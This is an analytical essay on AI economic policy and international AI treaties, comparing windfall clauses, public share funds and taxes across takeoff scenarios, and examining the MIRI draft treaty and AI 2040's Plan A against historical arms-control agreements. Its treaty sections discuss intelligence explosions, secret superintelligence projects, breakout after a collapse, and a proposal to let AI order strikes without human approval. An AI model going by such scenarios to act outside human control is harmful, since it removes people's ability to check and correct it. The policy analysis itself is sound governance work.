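In the slow scenarios, AI may earn little for years. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found no evidence as of July that AI had widely disrupted the labour market. It compares the AI investment boom to the canal, railway and internet booms, which ended in crashes. After a crash, a windfall clause or a profits levy would pay nothing but also cost taxpayers nothing. A fund that had bought shares at the peak would lose public money.

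The fund would own half of each AI company, so it would bear half of any loss. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if they fell by a quarter, the yearly payment would drop from about $1,030 to $770. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make its payments. If it sold 5% of its shares each year, it would have about 60% of them left after ten years. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance, since they are still struggling to make a profit.

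Even extremely useful AI might not be very profitable. If twenty developers sell similar models, competition will push prices down towards cost, and customers will get most of the benefit through cheaper goods and services. Lower prices help anyone with an income, but a lawyer who has lost her job will still need money for rent.

Competition would reduce payments under a windfall clause even more than payments under a levy. One company with profits equal to 10% of world output would owe about 1.8% of world output, while ten equal companies with the same total profit would together owe 0.09%, about a twentieth as much.

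A consumption tax doesn't have this problem. If households spent $60 trillion in a $90 trillion economy, a 10% tax would raise $6 trillion, or about $17,600 per person. Someone with average spending would get back what they had paid, but someone who spent $30,000 would pay $3,000 and come out about $14,600 ahead. Compute permits would also raise money in a competitive market, because the limit on compute would make developers bid for it. But permits work only if the main AI powers all enforce the limit.

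### If the money is out of reach

When power is concentrated, AI profits are likely to be large, and the problem is getting the owners, who already object, to pay. In NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders says Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "not enthusiastic" about giving up half the company. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders may challenge the transfer as unconstitutional. These firms still obey courts, but a firm the state depended on could refuse to pay.

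Owners can also make profits hard to find, for example by reporting them in another country or turning them into spending that benefits a company's founders. In a 2021 proposal, Altman gave this as a reason to tax company shares instead of profits, according to *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025).

Countries without AI firms have no AI profits to tax in any scenario. In the richest case in the table, the American levy raises $9 trillion. Sharing it equally worldwide would give each person roughly $1,100 a year, but American voters would have to give up more than $25,000 each. Even *AI 2040* gives people outside the United States a smaller dividend, on the grounds that equal payments are implausible.

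These countries could still tax the AI services their residents buy, through the value-added taxes most already have. They could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund does. But the poorest countries have little consumption to tax and no savings to invest, so Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* calls for a global dividend system. O'Keefe and colleagues see the ability to pay people across borders as a main advantage of the windfall clause over most taxes, though they accept that taxation might be better overall. A company can also sign a clause without waiting for a legislature.

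The table estimates how much each source would pay people in a country that hosts AI firms.

| Source of money | Slow, dispersed | Slow, concentrated | Fast, dispersed | Fast, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Nothing | Some, if courts enforce it | Little, because many firms split the profits | A fortune on paper, perhaps with nobody to enforce it |
| Public fund of AI shares | Little, with losses in a crash | A lot, if it bought early | Some, if it also owns firms that use AI | A lot, while shareholders keep their rights |
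| Levy on AI profits | Little | A lot, until the state depends on the firms | Little | Little, if the owners refuse |
| Consumption tax | Some | Some | A lot, if tax offices keep working | Some, while sellers still hand over the tax |
| Compute permits | Little | Some | A lot, if the main powers enforce the limit | Whatever the leader agrees to |

A broad share fund and a consumption tax complement each other best. The fund does well when profits are high, and the tax still brings in money even if competition eliminates profits. Neither is secure if one developer becomes more powerful than the state.

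### Shares now or taxes later

Korinek and Lockwood treat public funds as something to set up before AI displaces most workers. The shares these funds hold work as insurance because they pay most in the futures where wages, and the tax revenue from them, have collapsed. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but most people still have jobs.

Anthropic's framework delays public funds until unemployment is unprecedented, by which time shares in AI companies could be very expensive. If prices rose tenfold before the government bought, the same money would buy a tenth as much of each company. Anthropic also proposes an earlier step, at 5% unemployment, that would let existing personal investment accounts, which can now hold only index funds, hold shares in AI companies.

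A fund that buys AI shares early should expect only an ordinary return on average, because share prices already reflect what investors hope AI will earn. It may also pick the wrong companies. A government that waits to tax can see who made the money and how many people need help, but by then it may be too weak to collect.

A one-time tax paid in shares, as in Sanders's bill, would give the government a stake without having to buy it. In theory, taxing existing capital by surprise is efficient, because investors have already built the factories and data centres. Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical, because investors who fear that a government will do it again will build less. Mills proposes a law that would tax company shares only if an index of job disruption passed a set level. Investors would know the terms in advance, but in a fast takeoff the index might lag behind job losses.

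Public ownership also gives the government a reason to regulate leniently. Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* complains more broadly about the incentives of officials who sit in company boardrooms. Chip policy already creates a similar conflict. Stanford's *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches* notes that Washington has said it will take a share of Nvidia's revenue from chips sold to China, so the government would lose money by tightening export controls.

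A large dividend would extend this conflict to voters. If every citizen received $26,500 a year from AI profits, voters might see a six-month pause in AI development as a pay cut. Norway limits the problem by holding small stakes in thousands of companies, so its income doesn't depend much on any single firm. Sanders instead wants large stakes, so that his commission can use its votes to block harmful decisions. But each time the commission slowed a company down, it might also reduce the public's payment.

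### Could people defend a dividend they depend on?

Workers can strike, and governments have needed their labour, taxes and military service. Some historians and economists think this leverage helps explain why democracy and the welfare state grew after industrialisation. If AI removes the need for workers, people who live on a dividend might have no way to resist cuts to it.

Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already pay large sums to people whose labour employers don't value highly, especially the elderly. Each wealthy taxpayer also helps enforce the system on the others by funding the courts that pursue them if they cheat. Owners of AI could keep funding such a system and enforcing it on one another indefinitely.

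The example of the elderly is only partly reassuring, because most people who pay for pensions expect to need one, and many have parents who already do, whereas the owner of a leading AI company has no reason to expect to live on the dividend. Pensioners also live in democracies that still depend on workers. Alaska's dividend is a more direct test, with mixed results. Politicians there halved it even though nearly every voter receives it, but in more than forty years they haven't dared to abolish it.

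Trammell and Ho rank proposals by how much control they give people over the capital. Philanthropy gives none. Anthropic's cofounders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026), but the public has no right to any particular payment. With a cash income, people's only control is voting for politicians who may tax the owners. A public fund also gives the state shareholder votes and a claim on profits wherever the company moves. Shares in people's own names give them dividends and votes that don't pass through the state.

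A future government would find it harder to quietly take back personal shares than to cut a budget line, but people may sell their shares. After Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, many sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of buyers gained control of much of the economy. Trammell and Ho mention the option of forbidding people by law to sell their shares or borrow against them. This would also stop a poor family from using its main asset in an emergency.

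At the far end of Trammell and Ho's ranking, citizens could own particular machines and be able to shut them down, which would replace the power to strike. They offer this mainly to illustrate the principle, and acknowledge that giving people the means to disable critical infrastructure would be very dangerous if done badly. Ordinary shares avoid that danger, but a developer that could ignore a tax bill could also ignore its shareholders, or move its best models into a new company that the public didn't own. That would be harder if the public held the same class of shares as the developer's other investors, because the developer would have to cheat those investors too.

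## Could an AI treaty survive surprises?

A government can tax and inspect developers inside its borders, but it usually needs a rival country's consent to limit what that country builds. Countries record such consent in treaties, which are harder to change than laws because every party has a say. An AI treaty signed in 2027 might soon face a much cheaper way to train models, a leading developer in a country that never joined, or a takeoff that starts early or never comes.

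Drafters can prepare for surprises by limiting the treaty's term, so that the parties have to decide whether to continue. They can add an exit clause, which lets a party leave for good, or an escape clause, which lets it suspend some duties in an emergency and resume them later. They can also let the parties change details by a vote that binds everyone, without sending each change back to national legislatures for ratification.

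The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she reports that many have limited terms and most let a party withdraw, while only a minority have escape clauses. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she found that states were more likely to limit an agreement's term when they were less sure how its benefits would turn out. Negotiators clearly take surprises seriously, but it is harder to tell whether these provisions make treaties last, because states may add them mainly to the agreements they expect to be hardest to keep.

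### Three treaties that met surprises

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main ones, CFCs, by the end of the century. The parties can tighten the schedule for any listed chemical through an "adjustment", which binds every party about six months after official notice, including any that voted against it. If they can't reach consensus, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both developed and developing countries. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. As the evidence of damage grew and companies found substitutes, the parties agreed in 1990 to end rich countries' use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

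An AI treaty could similarly let members change a compute threshold by vote but require ratification to add a new kind of duty. Tightening limits would be harder than it was for CFCs, because substitutes made each cut in CFCs cheaper and nobody has a substitute for the most capable AI.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a limited term because countries such as Italy and West Germany didn't want to give up nuclear weapons forever before they knew how the treaty would work. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent, in a package that included a stronger review process and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. Countries without nuclear weapons thereby lost their strongest leverage, the threat to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers were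 slow to disarm. The extension also didn't stop North Korea from announcing its withdrawal in 2003.

A trial period could help hesitant countries sign an AI treaty. But if the trial ended during a takeoff, the leading country might gain a great deal by refusing to renew.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the US government worried more about missiles from countries such as North Korea. Russia wouldn't agree to loosen the limits enough, so the United States gave notice that December and left the following June. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty to cut nuclear warheads.

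The exit clause worked as written. The treaty ended because one party no longer wanted it, although neither had much trouble checking what the other had built. Russia could safely wait out the notice period because its missiles could still overwhelm any defence the United States was likely to build soon. In an 18-month AI takeoff, a country that gave six months' notice might be far ahead before the notice period ended.

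### An agreement to stop before superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with 15 articles. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers had a reliable way to align it.

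The first set of limits applies to the compute used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
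| Further training of an older model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

To enforce these limits, governments would have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared, continuously monitored facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models.

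The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but argue that a limit on compute alone would fail. If efficiency tripled every year, then in about four years a week's work on 16 chips would achieve as much as a banned run does today. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. This may be feasible at the leading companies, which employ only about 5,000 technical staff by the draft's estimate. Finding a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder.

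The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each would have a veto. The head of a technical body under the council could immediately change the compute limits or the boundaries of banned research if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is much faster than an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, but every other country would have to accept what two governments decided.

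The vetoes would let either country block a surprise inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, because the inspection would need the whole council's consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect both countries' intelligence services to supplement the formal inspections, but spy satellites can't detect what a chip is computing.

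Scher and colleagues' exit clause borrows the "supreme interests" wording of the ABM Treaty and extends the notice to 12 months. During that year, the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack its data centres later if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the NPT. A country determined to leave would probably keep its chips too, so the clause depends on whether the others would use force.

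Some of the facts behind the draft have already changed. Its upper limit was slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models in August 2025. If efficiency has tripled yearly since then, the same limit would now permit a model somewhat better than DeepSeek-V3. A more serious problem is the draft's focus on training, which Scher and colleagues chose because the models of 2025 didn't seem able to advance AI research much. They warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, inspectors would also have to control how people used existing models, which would be more invasive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is close to that point or has already passed it.

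### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It makes its recommendation through a story in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries declare their computing facilities, and the whole world stops training new models while negotiators work out the rules. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. An international Consortium decides which methods are too dangerous to use.

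Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which chip factories would sell only to licensed customers and both countries would send auditors. The plan would let the number of chips keep growing quickly because larger models that reason in readable language are probably easier to supervise than smaller ones built with cleverer but more opaque methods. A new algorithm can also leak to a secret project much more easily than a warehouse of chips can.

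Under an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction, the United States and China could each destroy the other's compute. Almost all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China's would be in Canada. Chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If one country detected a breach of the treaty, it could stop sending the messages and bomb the other's data centres.

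A country might still try to build superintelligence in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would have less than a 10% chance of success, which it thinks is too low to justify the attempt. A reader of its blog replied that China could gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the deal would still slow the United States. The chance of success therefore has to be low enough to deter a country that thinks it would lose little by failing.

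### What happens if the deal collapses

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects to letting compute grow during the pause. Under the plan, the world's compute would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, about five times faster. A collapse in 2033 would therefore make it 25 times faster, and one in 2040 would make it

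5<sup>4</sup> = 625

times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year would then take two weeks or less than a day. A defector could also immediately start using all the algorithms that companies had published but the Consortium had banned.

Forethought doubts that the threat of destruction would deter a country from breaching the treaty. Detecting a breach might take several days, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over, or the defector could have copied its best model elsewhere. The injured country might also decide not to retaliate because, as in nuclear deterrence, it would fear the other side's response. If China destroyed American data centres after a breach, it would lose its own in return, and it would still be behind if the Americans had saved their best model. To prevent rapid rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and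 robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

As one remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the bombing without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck two economies before anyone had time to check it.

A treaty can also end for ordinary political reasons. If it has the same chance *h* of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving *n* years is

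(1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 3 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 60% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 28% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 7% |

A treaty with a 5% risk of failing each year has only a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the AI Futures Project sees a 48% chance that the deal in its own plan would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years, or about 6% a year. The MIRI treaty might have to last for decades, so it would need a much lower yearly risk to have the same chance of lasting long enough. Real risks also vary from year to year, and would probably rise after a change of leader or when one side thought it could win.

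A treaty that might collapse can still be better than none. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% without a deal and 2% with one that lasts. If the deal has a 60% chance of lasting, and *c* is the chance of catastrophe after a collapse, the total risk is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × *c*.

The deal reduces the risk only if *c* is below 22%. But someone who puts the risk at 50% without a deal and 10% with a lasting one should accept the deal even if a collapse made catastrophe certain, because the total risk would still be only 46%. Forethought makes the same point without these numbers, arguing that a faster takeoff after a collapse hardly matters to people who already expect disaster but matters a great deal to those who think the default path is fairly safe.

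Forethought leans towards freezing hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they learned that this was safer, but persuading them to destroy existing chips would be very hard. Forethought admits that this approach would make it easier for secret projects to steal useful advances. The AI Futures Project considers a version of its plan that relies on limiting compute a serious alternative to the main one, so the two groups disagree less than the criticism suggests. The MIRI treaty largely avoids the problem because its council could cap yearly chip production.

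### Who decides, and would they sign?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for describing how countries would punish each other but not how they would settle disputes. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators approve of this but American ones want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China gives in. The essay argues that countries sign agreements partly to avoid such contests. Few would put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing what would happen before any punishment. Unlike an incoming missile, which radar can detect, the danger of a training method might be a matter of opinion among experts.

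One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system. He thought that even improvising case by case, with open research and a mutual threat, would improve on the present situation. That may be true once the deal exists, but it doesn't explain why a cautious government would sign. The MIRI draft does better by giving a country accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. But a dispute between the United States and China would still end in deadlock if neither gave way.

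Friedman objects more broadly that Plan A assumes states will accept whatever inspectors can verify. Washington might reject the deal because it would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, while Beijing might reject one that preserved a large American lead. Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries in the chip supply chain would also want something in return. Inspectors can detect a broken promise, but they can't give a country a reason to keep its promises as its power grows.

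The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a goal, not a forecast. Friedman reports that its individual authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening. In the exchange over the essay, the team member also argued that whichever country was falling behind would have more reason to want a deal. But both countries must want a deal at once, which is most likely when they are roughly equal or neither knows who will win.

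The ABM Treaty supports Friedman's view, because good verification didn't save it once American interests had changed. Better verification still makes a deal easier to reach, since a government that can't check on its rival has a strong reason not to sign. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that, with serious effort, countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. They may not make that effort.

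Both treaties also raise worries about government power. Under Plan A, officials could physically tap almost all AI computing. The critical essay points out that the plan guarantees users' privacy on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run without that guarantee. The plan's author replied that the alternatives would be worse for privacy, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would know less about them, and that the plan could still work with much more private use. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring chips and researchers is less dangerous than letting perhaps one to ten people control a superintelligence. Both arguments compare a treaty run as intended with a bad outcome without one, but a government could keep the surveillance and drop the safeguards.

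### How the treaties fare in the four scenarios

No country has signed either treaty, so the ratings below are judgements. They assume each commitment is in force before takeoff begins. A "conditional limit" is a training limit that countries ratify now but that takes effect only when a stated condition is met.

| Commitment | Slow, dispersed | Slow, concentrated | Fast, dispersed | Fast, concentrated |
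|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty | Poor, because it costs a lot for years and every new chipmaker must join | Fair, because there are few sites to inspect but the leader has little reason to stay | Good if it covers every serious developer | Good if the leader stays in, and nearly useless if it leaves |
| Plan A | Poor, because countries accept great vulnerability to avoid a distant danger | Fair, because it spreads the leader's research | Fair, because it slows the race but many countries could break out | Good while both sides can retaliate, and very dangerous if it collapses |
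| Conditional limit | Good, because it stays dormant | Fair, if the leader can't control the trigger | Good if inspectors are ready | Poor if the trigger comes late |
| Hotlines and verification research | Good | Good | Helpful but not enough | Helpful early, then of little use |

Both large treaties are designed mainly for a fast takeoff, and both work best while two countries control most of the compute. Mutual destruction gets more complicated with a third power. In an example from Forethought, Europe catches up and keeps some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States then has to trust China to destroy the rest if Europe cheats, and China and Europe might cheat together. The MIRI treaty is somewhat better suited to new powers because it can add them to its council, but each new member gets a veto.

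Timing may rule out both treaties even in the scenarios that suit them best. The ABM Treaty took from 1969 to 1972 to negotiate, and the first START treaty on nuclear warheads took nine years, with interruptions. Friedman notes that Plan A goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Plan A's scenario also assumes superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. If the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, negotiators would have to finish the deal during the takeoff it was meant to prevent.

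### If AI turns out slow or harmless

If AI progress stalled by itself, countries would lose little by banning further progress, but the rest of the treaty would still be a heavy burden. Under Plan A, countries would have moved their data centres abroad, published their companies' most valuable research and given a rival the means to cripple their economies. A reader of Astral Codex Ten wished Plan A covered in more depth a world in which self-improvement slows down or stops. The MIRI treaty would be less disruptive, but governments would still be questioning researchers about work that had turned out not to advance AI.

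If powerful AI would have been harmless, the biggest loss from restricting it would be the benefits people never received. Plan A gives up fewer of these benefits, because it lets chips and capabilities keep growing under supervision. Rodriguez and Cox describe an economy that still roughly doubles every year. The MIRI treaty would allow existing models and specialised research on drugs or materials, but not better general-purpose AI, so a scientist who needed such a system might wait decades.

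The MIRI treaty would also be hard to end after a mistake. Its council must agree unanimously to relax the limits. If American officials decided after ten years that AI was safe and Chinese officials didn't, the United States could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. The strict exit rule makes sense if AI is dangerous, but it would keep countries in a treaty they no longer needed if AI turned out to be safe. Drafters could reduce this problem by relaxing the limits in steps as independent reviewers approved alignment methods, though the two countries would then argue over who chose the reviewers.

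### Smaller commitments

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty has too little political support today, so they suggest building up to it. The United States and China might begin with a hotline between AI officials and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids or banks. They could then warn each other before large training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on what their most powerful systems do and which data centres they use. Friedman proposes similar steps, including visits to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for catastrophic abilities and some relief from export controls in return for cooperation. The Institute for Progress would use the two countries' existing AI dialogue for part of this work.

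If AI proves harmless, countries lose little by having set up hotlines or made promises about cyberattacks, and a country that abandons one of these steps gains no sudden military advantage. Hotlines also last, as shown by the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which has outlived the ABM Treaty and several other treaties. But a hotline can't stop a training run, and a promise about cyberattacks is hard to check when attackers hide their identity.

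Verification research helps a later treaty more because it shortens the wait before countries can rely on one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip-based checks able to withstand a skilled state would take two to five years to develop. Installing them would take longer. If engineers start only after leaders agree on a pause, inspectors will have to work inside the data centres in the meantime, or countries will have to switch the chips off. The research would be useful for the MIRI treaty, Plan A, or a much milder agreement.

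A conditional agreement goes further by settling the response in advance. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, had ratified it, so no country had to accept the limits while most of its competitors stayed out. An AI agreement could set a similar membership threshold and add a trigger based on capability, such as evaluators in both countries finding that AI does most AI research. The membership threshold mustn't be too demanding. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, and it still hasn't taken effect because some refuse.

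The main argument against starting small is that delay makes a large treaty harder. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread, governments to build secret facilities and researchers to find cheaper training methods while diplomats build trust. A conditional agreement reduces this problem only if countries start counting chips and training inspectors as soon as they ratify it, years before the limits take effect.
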